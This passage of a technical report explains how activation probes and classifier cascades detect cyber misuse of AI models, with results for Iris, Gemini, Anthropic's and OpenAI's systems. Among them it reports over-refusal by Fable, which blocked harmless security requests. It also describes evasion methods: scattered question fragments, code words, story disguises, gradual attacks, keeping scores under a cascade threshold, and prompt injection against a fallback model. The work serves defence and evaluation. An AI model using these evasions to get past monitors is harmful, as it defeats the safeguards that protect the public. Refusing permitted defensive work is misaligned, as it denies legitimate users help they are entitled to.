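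Other developers have used much more data. Cunningham and colleagues trained on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them about making biological weapons and half harmless. Iris was trained on 52,387 conversations, of which 24,322 contained something harmful. About 28,000 came from actual use, the team generated 17,000 automatically, and outside vendors supplied 7,000. Half of all the conversations were longer than 18,600 tokens.

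For the generated conversations, the researchers wrote descriptions of a user's goal and of the computer system the model would work on. One language model then played the user, and another responded and used software tools. The tools either ran in an isolated environment or returned results made up by a language model. Made-up results are cheaper and allow for systems such as a power-plant server, but they can become inconsistent in long sessions. This appears to do little harm to training, since probes trained on made-up results scored 0.892 on conversations in which the tools really ran, compared with 0.903 for probes trained on real results.

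A more serious problem is that generated conversations differ from what customers and outside testers type. When Iris trained only on generated data, it scored 0.698 on conversations from actual use and from vendors. A mixed training set of about the same size raised that score to 0.836 and lowered the score on generated conversations by only 0.007. A developer without access to real traffic would therefore probably build a noticeably worse probe, no matter how many conversations it generated.

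Detection also improved with more training data, up to the full set of about a million labelled passages, with no clear sign of levelling off. With 10,000 passages, Iris did about as well as the probe without memory, and its advantage in finding harmful passages appeared only as the training set grew.

Some developers may have very few harmful examples. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples*, studied this problem using probes for spam and dishonesty. When they had only a handful of examples of what they wanted to detect, training with many negative examples worked better on average than training with a balanced set. Iris had plenty of both, with 233,735 harmful passages and 807,337 harmless ones, and its training gave the two groups equal total weight.

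### Labelling passages instead of conversations

Suppose a user asks for help stealing passwords, the model refuses, and the user then asks for advice on choosing a strong password. A single label for the whole conversation would be "harmful", even though most of the text is not. A probe trained on such labels gets little information about which part was harmful.

Alfano and colleagues avoided this by labelling each passage separately, as described earlier. Each passage, which they call a chunk, held one request, action or explanation. When reasoning by the model under test led to a harmful command, both could be in the same passage, so an alarm during the reasoning counted as correct.

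To test whether labeling individual passages was worth the effort, the researchers trained matched pairs of recurrent probes, one on passage labels and the other on a single label per conversation. They did this at three training speeds and got similar results each time. The scores below are from the slowest speed.

| Training labels | Finding harmful requests | Finding harmful help from the model | Finding harmful conversations |
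|---|---|---|---|
| Passages | 0.900 | 0.863 | 0.947 |
| Whole conversations | 0.641 | 0.614 | 0.958 |

Whole-conversation labels were slightly better for deciding whether a conversation contained any harm, and they take much less work to produce. They may be enough for a developer who only wants a list of suspicious sessions to review later. Passage labels are far better for interrupting the harmful part of a conversation and letting the rest continue.

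A label for a passage still doesn't identify the tokens that made it harmful. Iris handles this with a method adapted from *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which gives the highest-scoring tokens in a passage the most weight in training. If $s_t$ is a token's score before the logistic function, its weight and the error for the whole passage are

$$\alpha_t = \frac{e^{s_t/\eta}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\eta}}, \qquad L = \sum_t \alpha_t\,\ell(s_t, y)$$

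Here $\ell$ is the same cross-entropy as before, computed for each token. The temperature $\eta$ determines how sharply the weight concentrates on the highest-scoring tokens. Iris uses 0.1, which gives a token about 22,000 times the weight of one that scores one point lower. Training mostly raises the highest score in a harmful passage and lowers the highest score in a harmless one. Lowering the score in a harmless passage helps because its highest-scoring token is the most likely to cause a false alarm.

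The labels are a weak point because a language model produced all of them. The procedure could leave uncertain passages unlabelled, but in the test data it did so for only 99 of about 117,000. Companies often disagree about dual-use work, so the model probably labelled many passages that human experts would argue about.

The labelling model also made mistakes. Alfano and colleagues read passages from harmful conversations that Iris had flagged but that were labelled harmless, and many appeared to be harmful. The test labels come from the same procedure as the training labels, so the reported recall of 93.1% measures how well Iris agrees with the labelling model, not how well it would agree with people. The comparison with text classifiers also favours Iris somewhat, because Iris was trained on labels from a much longer procedure, while the classifiers judged each passage in a single step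 and had no training on these labels.

### The cost of running a probe

A separate text classifier has to process the whole conversation again. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that using Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, to screen conversations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25% to the cost of running Sonnet. A probe needs far less computation. Iris performs about 690,000 arithmetic operations per token. Beam uses about 23 billion of its parameters for each token, or about 46 billion operations by the usual rule of thumb of two per parameter. Iris therefore adds less than 0.002% to Beam's computation.

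The probe has a larger effect on speed, because the serving system has to move the activations to it and wait for the score. Alfano and colleagues measured this effect with Beam running on four graphics processors (GPUs) and serving 1 to 64 people at once. The system released each piece of text only after its score had arrived, which allows a developer to stop harmful output before the user sees it. A developer who only records alerts for later review could presumably avoid most of the wait.

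The 0.6% slowdown mentioned earlier was measured with 64 users and the probe on a dedicated fifth GPU. When the probe shared one of the four existing GPUs, output fell by 4.8%, although slightly longer measuring periods account for about 0.8 points of that. Sharing also increased the typical wait for the first piece of text from 288 to 385 milliseconds. The typical time for a complete response rose from 3.16 seconds to 3.72 with a shared GPU and to 3.50 with a dedicated one.

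The 0.6% figure doesn't include the price of the extra GPU. Going from four GPUs to five adds 25% more hardware for almost the same output, so output per GPU falls by about 20%. Unless one extra GPU can serve several copies of the model, sharing is cheaper for a developer that can accept the longer wait.

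## Setting the alarm threshold and adding a second check

A probe gives every token a harm score, and the developer decides how high a score should raise the alarm. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also interrupts more harmless work. Because attackers make up so little of the traffic, even a high threshold can produce mostly false alarms. Developers therefore often use a slower, more accurate classifier to check what the probe flags.

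### Why most alarms are false

A service might have a million sessions, 100 of them harmful, and a detector with 93% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.56%. The traffic figures are invented, but the detector's figures are close to Iris's results in two different tests. Alfano and colleagues measured recall on harmful passages and the false-positive rate on 3,217 harmless coding sessions from a collection called SWE-chat.

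The detector catches 93 of the 100 harmful sessions. It also flags 0.56% of the 999,900 harmless ones, or about 5,600, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are true. Suppose a second check confirms 95% of the true alarms and 2% of the false ones (these figures are invented too).

| | Harmful sessions | Harmless sessions | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 100 | 999,900 | |
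| After the probe | 93 | about 5,600 | 1.6% |
| After the second check | 88 | about 112 | 44% |

If $\pi$ is the share of sessions that are harmful, $R$ the recall and $F$ the false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}$$

When $\pi$ is this small, reducing $F$ helps far more than raising $R$. Perfect recall would raise the share of alarms that are real only from 1.6% to about 1.8%. Without a second check, the false-positive rate would have to fall 60-fold, to about 0.009%, for half the alarms to be real.

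Only a very large test can show that a detector is that good. GLM-5.3 Flash, one of the text classifiers that Alfano and colleagues tested, flagged none of the 3,217 SWE-chat sessions, but the 95% confidence interval for its false-positive rate extends to 0.12%. At that rate, it would raise about 1,200 false alarms in a million sessions.

The second check dismisses about five of the real alarms, and it can't recover the seven attacks that the probe missed. A false-alarm rate of 1 in 50 is also harder to achieve than it sounds, because the only harmless sessions that reach the second check are those the probe has already wrongly flagged. A classifier that wrongly flags 1 in 50 ordinary sessions may do much worse on these.

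The second check cuts a harmless session's chance of a false alarm from about 1 in 180 to about 1 in 9,000, but even then, more than half the flagged users in the example are innocent. Whether that is good enough depends on whether an alarm blocks the user or only queues the session for review.

### Weighing false alarms against missed attacks

To choose a threshold, a developer has to decide how many false alarms one more caught attack is worth. Kramár and colleagues wrote their answer for the Gemini probe as a weighted error, and chose the threshold that made it smallest:

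$$E = \frac{\sum_i w_i e_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $e_i$ is the error rate on one set of prompts and $w_i$ is the weight of that kind of error. A false alarm on ordinary traffic has a weight of 50, a missed attack 5, and a false alarm on a harmless security question 2.

The weight of 50 means that one more percentage point of false alarms on ordinary traffic is worthwhile only if the probe catches more than ten additional percentage points of attacks. The researchers wanted the probe almost never to flag ordinary prompts, but they tolerated more false alarms on security questions. Under their weights, catching one more percentage point of attacks justifies up to 2.5 percentage points more false alarms on those questions. These false alarms mostly affect defenders.

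These weights apply to error rates, not to numbers of sessions. In the invented traffic above, one percentage point of the harmless sessions is about 10,000 sessions, and one percentage point of the attacks is a single session. One missed attack therefore counts as much as about 1,000 false alarms, even though the false-alarm rate has the larger weight.

The weight of 2 seems not to have affected the threshold. According to the paper's list of datasets, the prompts used to choose thresholds included ordinary requests and short attacks but no harmless security questions. The weight mattered only when the team scored the finished probes. At its threshold, the selected probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts and 6.7% of short harmless security questions, and missed 8.6% of short attacks.

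### Counting false alarms by conversation

Alfano and colleagues set Iris's threshold based on whole conversations, because one false flag can interrupt a harmless conversation. Their system flags a conversation as soon as any passage crosses the threshold, so small error rates on individual passages add up.

The training conversations had about 20 labelled passages each on average. If every harmless passage had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a session of 20 passages would have an 18% chance of at least one, and a session of 100 would have a 63% chance. Keeping the rate at 5% for a 20-passage session would require a rate of about 0.26% per passage. (Errors probably cluster in the same sessions, which would make the problem somewhat less severe.)

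The researchers first set separate thresholds for users' requests and the model's responses, because harmless requests and harmless responses tend to get different scores. They chose the thresholds so that each flagged the same share of harmless passages. They then moved both thresholds by the same amount until at most 5% of the harmless validation sessions raised any alarm. They repeated the procedure with a stricter target of 1%.

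A false-positive target set on one collection of sessions doesn't produce exactly the same rate on another. At the 5% setting, Iris flagged 5.44% of the harmless sessions in the main test but only 0.56% of those in SWE-chat. The 1% setting reduced the SWE-chat figure to 0.09% but caught fewer attacks. On single requests from CyberSecEval, a test published by Meta, the 1% setting lowered the false-positive rate from 5.7% to 2.0% and recall from 78.7% to 67.6%.

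The three text classifiers in the study flagged between 0% and 0.09% of the SWE-chat sessions at the 5% setting. They judged whole sessions instead of scoring every token, so the comparison with probes isn't exact, but it suggests that a text classifier could dismiss many of a probe's false alarms. It would probably also dismiss some correct alarms, since Kimi K3 caught fewer harmful passages than Iris did in the main test.

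### Sending uncertain cases to a second model

A cascade uses a cheap detector to settle the clear cases and a costlier one for the rest. Kramár and colleagues gave their probe two thresholds, $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$. If $p$ is the probe's score for a prompt, the decision is

$$
\text{decision} =
\begin{cases}
\text{harmless} & \text{if } p \le \tau_1 \\
\text{the language model's verdict} & \text{if } \tau_1 < p < \tau_2 \\
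\text{harmful} & \text{if } p \ge \tau_2
\end{cases}
$$

Moving the thresholds apart sends more prompts to the language model, which raises the cost. The simplest method places them the same distance on either side of the probe's ordinary alarm threshold. The researchers also let the two move independently, which makes sense when a false alarm and a missed attack are not equally harmful. They recorded the cost and the weighted error for each pair of thresholds, then looked for the pairs with the lowest error at each cost.

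The selected probe had a weighted error of 2.64%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as a text classifier, had 2.04%. Using the probe and consulting Flash on about 8% of prompts gave a lower error than either alone. Kramár and colleagues also report that a cascade beat Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. That cascade presumably consulted Flash less often, since using Flash on 8% of prompts should cost about 8% as much as using it on all of them.

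Sending more prompts to Flash eventually increased the error, which suggests that the probe was more reliable than Flash on the prompts the probe scored most confidently. Replacing Flash with the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro gave worse results at every cost, even though the researchers left the cost of Pro's reasoning out of the comparison.

The evidence for these rankings is weak, because the error bars are wide and overlap for most settings. The researchers also identified the best thresholds from the test results, which may make the cascade look slightly better than it would on new prompts. The cost saving is much more certain than the accuracy gain, because the probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language models.

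A cascade also can't correct the probe's confident errors. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote attacks as stories, the selected probe missed 42% of them and Flash missed 21%. Flash can catch the probe's misses only if they score above $\tau_1$, so an attacker who learns to keep the score below $\tau_1$ avoids the second check.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published more detail than most developers about how its cascades evolved, although the experiments concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons rather than hacking. Its original Constitutional Classifiers, from January 2025, were language models that screened prompts and responses separately. They were named after the constitution, a set of written rules that guided the creation of their training data. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that these classifiers increased computation by 23% and refused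 0.38% of real traffic.

Later in 2025, Cunningham and colleagues studied cheaper first stages. Their cascade had one threshold, so the first stage could clear a prompt but could not block it. If $C_1$ and $C_2$ are the costs of the two stages and $f$ is the fraction of harmless prompts that reach the second, the total cost is

$$C = C_1 + f\,C_2$$

The formula leaves out harmful prompts because they are too rare to affect the total much. With a moving-average probe as the first stage, the cascade cost less than a tenth as much as the strongest classifier alone, with no significant loss of accuracy.

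In some settings, the cascade was slightly more accurate than the strong classifier alone. The researchers think this is because the two stages made different mistakes. With a low first threshold, the probe removed many harmless prompts that the strong classifier would have flagged, but few harmful ones. However, nobody in the study attacked the cascade directly, and Cunningham and colleagues warn that it might be easier to find prompts that reliably fool the first stage.

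*Constitutional Classifiers++* (often called CC++) addresses attacks that got around the original system. Attackers could scatter pieces of a forbidden question through a codebase and ask the model to reassemble them. They could also have the model use code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemicals, so that the response looked innocent to a classifier that hadn't read the prompt. Anthropic built an exchange classifier, which reads the response together with the prompt. It was harder to fool but took 50% more compute to run.

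Anthropic then put a smaller language model in front of it. This first stage cost about a third as much per exchange as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. If the second stage costs 1 unit per exchange, the two stages together average 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units, and the first stage accounts for 77% of that. Further savings therefore had to come mainly from the first stage.

The final system replaced the small model with a linear probe that reads the activations of the protected model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe adds almost no computation and passed on about 5.5% of traffic, so total compute falls to about 0.055 units. That matches the roughly eightfold reduction Anthropic reported over the previous cascade.

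The probe also keeps some influence after it passes an exchange on. The second stage, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 trained for the task, produces its own score, and the system combines the two:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

These are scores before the logistic function. Suppose the system blocks any exchange with a combined score above 0. If the probe's score is 2 and the classifier's is −1, the combined score is 0.65 and the system blocks the exchange. If the classifier's score is −3, the combined score is −0.25 and the exchange goes through. In Gemini's cascade, by contrast, the language model's classification of an uncertain prompt replaces the probe's. Combining the scores helped because the probe's results were less correlated with the classifier's than two language-model classifiers' results were with each other.

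The table compares the four systems. A jailbreak counts as serious if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

| System | Computing cost (first system = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found per million attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
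| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small model, then exchange classifier | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then combined score | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Most of the fall in refusals highlighted in the paper, from 0.38% to 0.05%, came before the probe was added. Anthropic's newer version of the original design already had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, and the final system refused slightly more than the two before it.

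The improvement in security over the previous cascade is also uncertain. Testers spent about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts on the final system and found one serious jailbreak. At the previous cascade's rate, the expected number was fewer than two. No attack got the model to answer all eight questions in the required detail. The probe's clearest benefit is that the system needs much less compute, with no sign that it became weaker.

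A first stage can raise many false alarms and still be usable, as the final system shows. In a month of real traffic, the probe sent about 110 exchanges to the second stage for every one that the system would have refused. Anthropic ran this trial in the background, so the probe's mistakes used some computation but did not interrupt anyone.

Cyber misuse may be harder for a cascade to detect, because harmless programming looks much more like hacking than most everyday requests look like weapons research. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* (2026) reports that Anthropic trained the classifiers for Claude Fable 5's two-stage system on cyber exchanges that broke its rules and on attacks from automated testers.

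Users still reported many false alarms. Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive security research at IBM, said Fable rejected even a request to read a blog post loosely related to cybersecurity. Another security researcher, Matt Suiche, said asking for "secure code" was enough to trigger the safeguards. A second stage removes a false alarm only when it disagrees with the first stage's decision to flag the request. Some of these blocks were also deliberate, because Fable's safeguards had a wide safety margin.

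### OpenAI's probe

OpenAI also uses probes against cyber misuse. Its *path to astra* (2026) lists them among the safeguards the company added for GPT-5.6, alongside trained refusals, other classifiers and later review of suspicious activity.

The attention probe with decay that OpenAI described in November 2026 comes from *Training activation classifiers for safety and alignment*, by Makelov and colleagues. Alfano and colleagues write that the probe first passes each token's activations through a small neural network, as Gemini's attention probe does, and that its training data has one label per conversation turn.

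The decay probably keeps new tokens from losing influence as the conversation grows. If all tokens started with equal weight and each lost 0.1% of its weight with every new token, the total weight would never exceed that of 1,000 new tokens, so the latest token would always have at least a thousandth of the influence. Without decay, its share in a 100,000-token session would be a hundred times smaller.

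Labels for each turn are more precise than one label for a whole conversation but less precise than Iris's passage labels. Alfano and colleagues found that a related attention probe flagged 1.62% of the SWE-chat sessions, compared with 0.56% for Iris. But they built that probe themselves with passage labels, so the result is only weak evidence about OpenAI's probe.

OpenAI has also built a cascade to detect dangerous behaviour by its own models, rather than misuse by customers. SecurityWeek reported that activation classifiers inspect every token the model generates and pass anomalies to a further automated stage. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to computing costs and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. A probe's calculations account for a tiny fraction of that added cost, so most of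 it probably comes from the later checks or from moving the activations to the probe.

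## Testing how well a detector works

A recall figure is hard to interpret without a description of the test cases. At the same setting, Iris caught 93.1% of the harmful passages in long sessions but 78.7% of the harmful requests in a set of short questions. Its false-positive rate varied even more. Developers therefore test a detector on several kinds of harmful and harmless work, then have someone attack it.

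### Long sessions

Alfano and colleagues ran their main test on 6,282 conversations not used to train Iris, of which 2,828 contained at least one harmful passage. The table compares Iris with the text classifier built on Kimi K3 under the two limits on false alarms described earlier, 5% and 1% of harmless validation conversations. That classifier caught the most harmful passages of the three text classifiers at the 5% limit.

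| | Iris, 5% limit | Kimi K3, 5% limit | Iris, 1% limit | Kimi K3, 1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful passages caught | 93.1% | 72.7% | 65.0% | 27.7% |
| Harmless passages flagged | 10.8% | 7.2% | 1.6% | 0.9% |
| Harmful conversations caught | 94.1% | 92.6% | 80.2% | 64.9% |
| Harmless conversations flagged | 5.4% | 5.9% | 1.0% | 1.2% |

At the 5% limit, Iris leads by 20 points on passages but by only 1.5 points on conversations. A conversation counts as caught if any of its passages raises an alarm. The harmful conversations averaged about nine harmful passages each, so a classifier that misses a quarter of those passages will usually still catch at least one. A developer who only wants a list of conversations to review would therefore gain little accuracy from Iris at this limit. The gain is larger for a developer who wants to interrupt the harmful part, or who can tolerate only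 very few false alarms.

Iris also flagged more harmless passages than Kimi K3 did at the 5% limit, so part of its 20-point lead comes from a more sensitive setting. The setting doesn't explain the whole lead, because Iris also scored higher on the researchers' main measure, which compares detectors at equal false-positive rates (0.884, against 0.781 for Kimi K3).

Most of Iris's lead over Kimi K3 came from passages in which the model itself gave harmful help. Iris caught 92.4% of these and Kimi K3 caught 67.5%. Iris caught 94.7% of harmful requests from users, compared with 84.9% for Kimi K3.

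Iris wrongly flagged 21% of the harmless passages in conversations that also contained harm, but only 0.8% of the passages in entirely harmless conversations. The higher rate is less serious than it looks, because some of those passages may have been mislabelled as harmless, and a false alarm in an attacker's session does little damage.

A detector can also flag a harmful conversation too late. Iris's first alarm came before the first harmful passage in 10% of harmful conversations, during it in 56%, and after it in 28%, when the model might already have given some help. Iris raised no alarm in the remaining 6%. The 94.1% recall for conversations includes the late alarms, so it overstates how well Iris could stop harm before it happens.

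Iris was less accurate on conversations from actual use than on generated ones. At the 5% limit, it caught 97.8% of the harmful generated conversations and flagged 2.5% of the harmless ones. On conversations from actual use, it caught 92.5% of the harmful ones and flagged 6.9% of the harmless ones. A developer who tested only on generated conversations would greatly underestimate how many false alarms customers would get.

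All these figures still depend on the AI judge's labels. Having security experts label a sample independently would show how often the judge was wrong.

### Ordinary programming and short security questions

At the 5% setting, Iris wrongly flagged 18 of the 3,217 ordinary programming sessions in SWE-chat, a false-positive rate of 0.56%. The text classifiers built on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash flagged three, one and none, respectively.

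Alfano and colleagues tested three probes on SWE-chat and found that Iris flagged the fewest sessions longer than 128,000 tokens. There were too few sessions to say much about minor differences.

A detector that does well on ordinary programming may still wrongly flag security professionals. CyberSecEval includes 750 harmless security requests for testing whether a model refuses too much. At the same setting, Iris flagged 5.7% of these, about ten times its rate for SWE-chat sessions, even though each was a single request rather than a whole session.

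The researchers combined these with 1,000 harmful requests about techniques in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. At similar false-positive rates, the text classifiers caught more of the harmful requests than Iris did. For example, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash caught 74.8% of them and flagged 2.3% of the harmless requests, while Iris at its stricter setting caught 67.6% and flagged 2.0%.

Iris had the highest average score of the detectors across all possible false-positive rates. But most of that range is irrelevant in practice, because no service could block half its harmless customers. At rates below 10%, Iris scored 0.867, while the three text classifiers scored between 0.877 and 0.893. Each score has a margin of error of about 0.01, so Iris may be no worse than the weakest text classifier.

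Iris was trained mainly on long sessions, where its memory is useful, and a single request contains little for that memory to store. The simple attention probe scored 0.873 on this test, though it was much weaker than Iris on long sessions. A developer might therefore choose a different detector depending on whether its customers mostly ask short questions or run long coding sessions.

The harmful and harmless requests used for the CyberSecEval result came from two separate tests, so they may differ in style as well as purpose. Part of a detector's score could therefore come from recognizing the style.

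### Gradual and disguised attacks

Attackers don't always state their purpose in the first message. Kramár and colleagues tested their detectors on generated conversations that become clearly malicious only over several turns, and on similar ones that stay harmless.

The table also covers the attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro disguised as stories. Rewriting can accidentally remove the harmful request, so an automated check confirmed that the model's answer to each rewritten prompt was still harmful.

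| Detector | Gradual attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed | Harmless gradual conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected Gemini probe | 26% | 42% | 11% |
| Probe found by AlphaEvolve | 32% | 28% | 7% |
| Linear probe with moving average | 5% | 14% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14% | 21% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21% | 34% | 13% |

No detector in the table did well on all three measures. The moving-average probe missed the fewest attacks, but it flagged three quarters of the harmless conversations. Of the two language models, Pro raised fewer false alarms but missed more attacks. The two models may therefore differ more in how readily they flag a conversation than in how well they distinguish attacks from harmless conversations.

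The false-alarm rates are rough. The paper's more precise values are all multiples of 1/61, so the test probably contained only 61 harmless conversations. One more false alarm would then raise the rate by 1.6 percentage points.

The selected probe did much better on jailbreaks that were already public. Its training data included no jailbreaks, yet it missed only 2.4% of attacks that used public ones, compared with 8.7% for Flash and 10.6% for Pro. A developer who tested only on known jailbreaks would have concluded that the probe was better than both language models, even though it was worse than both on newly disguised attacks.

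These detectors read only the user's prompts. A detector that also reads the model's answers would presumably catch some of the attacks they missed, because the answer has to contain the harmful help. But Kramár and colleagues write that their methods do not significantly reduce the success rate of attacks that adapt to the defence.

### Replaying attacks that had worked

A detector should also be tested on attacks that have already got past the model's own refusals, because those attacks matter most. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, had used its automated attacker, Shade, against Beam without a probe. Shade made 15,507 attempts to produce 88 kinds of harmful behaviour, and Gray Swan's automated judge rated 1,282 of them (8.27%) successful.

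Alfano and colleagues then replayed the successful attempts with Iris running. At the 5% setting, Iris flagged 1,171 of them before Beam began to answer and another 24 during the answer. That left 87 successful attempts unflagged, or 0.56% of all attempts.

The reduction is smaller when counted by behaviour. Without the probe, Shade succeeded at least once for 77 of the 88 behaviours. With it, 16 behaviours still had at least one success that Iris did not flag. That is a 79% reduction, compared with 93% for the total number of unflagged successes. The count by behaviour matters more when an attacker needs only one success and can keep trying.

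Shade had no chance to adapt, because it got no feedback on which attempts Iris would have flagged. An attacker facing the live system might notice being blocked and try something else. Gray Swan also supplied some of Iris's training conversations, so the recorded attacks may have resembled its training data more than another attacker's would.

In another experiment in the same paper, Reflection's own automated attacker tried to get Beam to carry out 100 harmful cyber tasks while Beam's defences stayed fixed. It succeeded on half of them within 30 queries per task and on 84% within 256. A success rate based on a few attempts can therefore greatly understate what an attacker achieves with many. The attacker did not face Iris, so these rates don't measure how often it would beat the probe.

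### Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1

Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports tests of a complete deployed system, which consists of a probe, a classifier that checks what the probe flags, and the model behind them. Anthropic measured coverage, the share of harmful examples that the system flags, across both the prohibited and high-risk categories of its policy. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the card, interprets the card as showing 100% coverage, meaning that the test is fully saturated.

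A perfect score shows that the system covers the kinds of request in the test, but not how much margin it has or whether the next version is better. The classifiers also fired consistently on all the hacking benchmarks Anthropic tried. Flagged requests usually go to Claude Opus 4.8, so Fable 5.1 scored almost the same as that older model on them.

Anthropic measured false positives on samples of real traffic. In one test, a language model separated searches for vulnerabilities in source code, which Fable 5.1 should allow, from searches for vulnerabilities in compiled programs, which it should block. Fable 5.1 blocked fewer of the source-code searches than Fable 5 did, and about as many as Opus 5 did. Much of the drop from Fable 5 probably comes from the change in policy, because Fable 5 was supposed to block some of those searches.

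The sample also probably contains few of the requests that monitoring probes overlook, because Anthropic drew it from traffic that its own probes had picked out. The test is therefore better at showing whether the system blocks too much than whether it misses anything.

A second sample is more informative about the classifiers themselves because it consisted of purely defensive work that the policy had allowed all along, such as writing secure code, patching known flaws and responding to break-ins. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly less of this work than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5 or Claude Sonnet 5. The Terminal-Bench loss that paddo pointed out is another sign of false alarms.

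Anthropic tested robustness with an automated attacker, a language model without safety restrictions that, unlike Shade in the Iris test, could adapt. It could make up to 400 calls to the protected model, learned when the safeguards had blocked it, and could return to an earlier point and try again. Its goals included ransomware, large-scale data theft and the exploitation of known vulnerabilities. An automated check tested whether it had achieved each goal in an isolated environment, so the result didn't depend on a judge's opinion of the conversation.

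The attacker succeeded 4.5% of the time against Fable 5.1 and 4.6% against Fable 5, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*. Anthropic had changed the set of tasks since its earlier system cards, but it ran the new set on both models, so this comparison is fair.

If every run had an independent 4.5% chance of success, an attacker would have about a 50% chance of at least one success in 15 runs. Successes probably cluster in the easier tasks, so repeated attempts at a hard task would help less than that. But a human attacker might find approaches that the automated one did not.

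Blocking a request can also weaken the system if an older model then takes over. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page. The same commentary reports that 21 of the 29 successful injection attacks in Anthropic's browser tests worked against the older model that had taken over after a block. Testing only the detector would not reveal this problem.

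### Outside testers

A developer's own testers may share its blind spots, so Anthropic also hired outside companies to attack Fable 5.1. One of them, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests trying to reproduce exploits for publicly known vulnerabilities. Anthropic reports that the company found no universal jailbreak (one that works across many tasks) and got no complete, working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone.

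Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic reviewed them and decided one was work its policy allows. Six of the others produced no working exploit. The remaining four ended with an exploit, but Fable 5.1 did not supply the critical steps in any of them. Anthropic expects that weaker models alone could achieve comparable results, although it doesn't report a test of this.

10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing an attacker could use as a weapon. Gray Swan tried Shade on 24 files with known vulnerabilities and got no working exploits. Gray Swan also tried to extract answers to 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions, and got useful information for two of the dual-use questions.

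A limited test can miss weaknesses. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had more success against the launch version of Fable 5. SC Media reports that within a few hours the institute had developed a jailbreak for single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two days, it had extended the jailbreak to some multi-step malicious actions, but it did not complete a long attack. The institute warned that it had to adapt its methods during a short test, so the time it took doesn't show how Fable 5's safeguards compare with others.

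Developers can also retrain a detector after someone reports a jailbreak, and then test it on that technique. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Fable 5's new classifier blocked, in more than 99% of cases, the technique that led to the model's withdrawal in June 2026. This result shows that the classifier works against a known technique, but provides much less evidence about techniques that nobody has reported yet.

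### Rating how serious a jailbreak is

Success rates count all jailbreaks equally, but one that reveals a textbook fact is far less dangerous than one that produces exploits for any target. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) to give developers and governments common terms for describing such differences. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (none, or "informational") through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

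A jailbreak gets a score on each of four axes:

- *Capability gain* is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. It gets the top score of 4 if it produces expert-level work, or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused. The score is lower if many of the outputs are wrong and only an expert could tell which ones work.
- *Breadth* is how many different targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
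- *Ease of weaponisation* is how little effort and skill with language models someone needs to turn the technique into a working attack, once they know it.
- *Discoverability* is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public technique gets full marks. One that took specialists months to find, or that a trusted researcher has kept confidential, scores 0.

The sum of the scores gives an initial level, which Anthropic can raise but not lower. It might raise the level if a narrow technique revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, if no fix were likely soon, or if the technique became more dangerous in combination with another, because the total alone could understate the risk in each case.

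If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, no matter how public or easy to use it is. In the earlier Log4Shell example, Anthropic rates the December 2021 jailbreak as more serious because it assumes that no other tool or model could find the flaw at the time, but it rates the same result today as CJS-0.

The technique that led to Fable 5's withdrawal would probably score low on capability gain too, since Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. The four exploits that involved Fable 5.1 in the Trajectory Labs test would also score low on some axes, because the approaches worked only on particular tasks and took a lot of manual effort, and weaker models might have done as well.

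A rating can also rise without any change to the model, because discoverability can increase suddenly if someone publishes a secret technique. Ratings depend on judgement too, and two people could easily disagree about whether an output "significantly accelerates" an expert. A developer has an interest in the lower score, and the rule against lowering the initial level does not prevent low scores on the individual axes.

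Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that it had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5, Fable 5.1 or Opus 5. It describes a critical jailbreak as one that is easy to find, easy to turn into an attack and effective across many tasks, on a model that gives attackers a large advantage. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* points out that Anthropic could say the same even if it knew of jailbreaks just below that level. Outsiders would learn more from the number of jailbreaks found at each level.

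## Responding to alerts and giving verified defenders access

When a detector flags a request, the developer can record it, send it to a person for review, pass it to a weaker model, block it, or restrict the user's account. Milder responses do less harm when the flag is wrong, but they do less to stop an attack in progress. Because a conversation rarely shows who the user is, developers have also begun to verify some users and loosen safeguards for them.

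### From a log entry to a closed account

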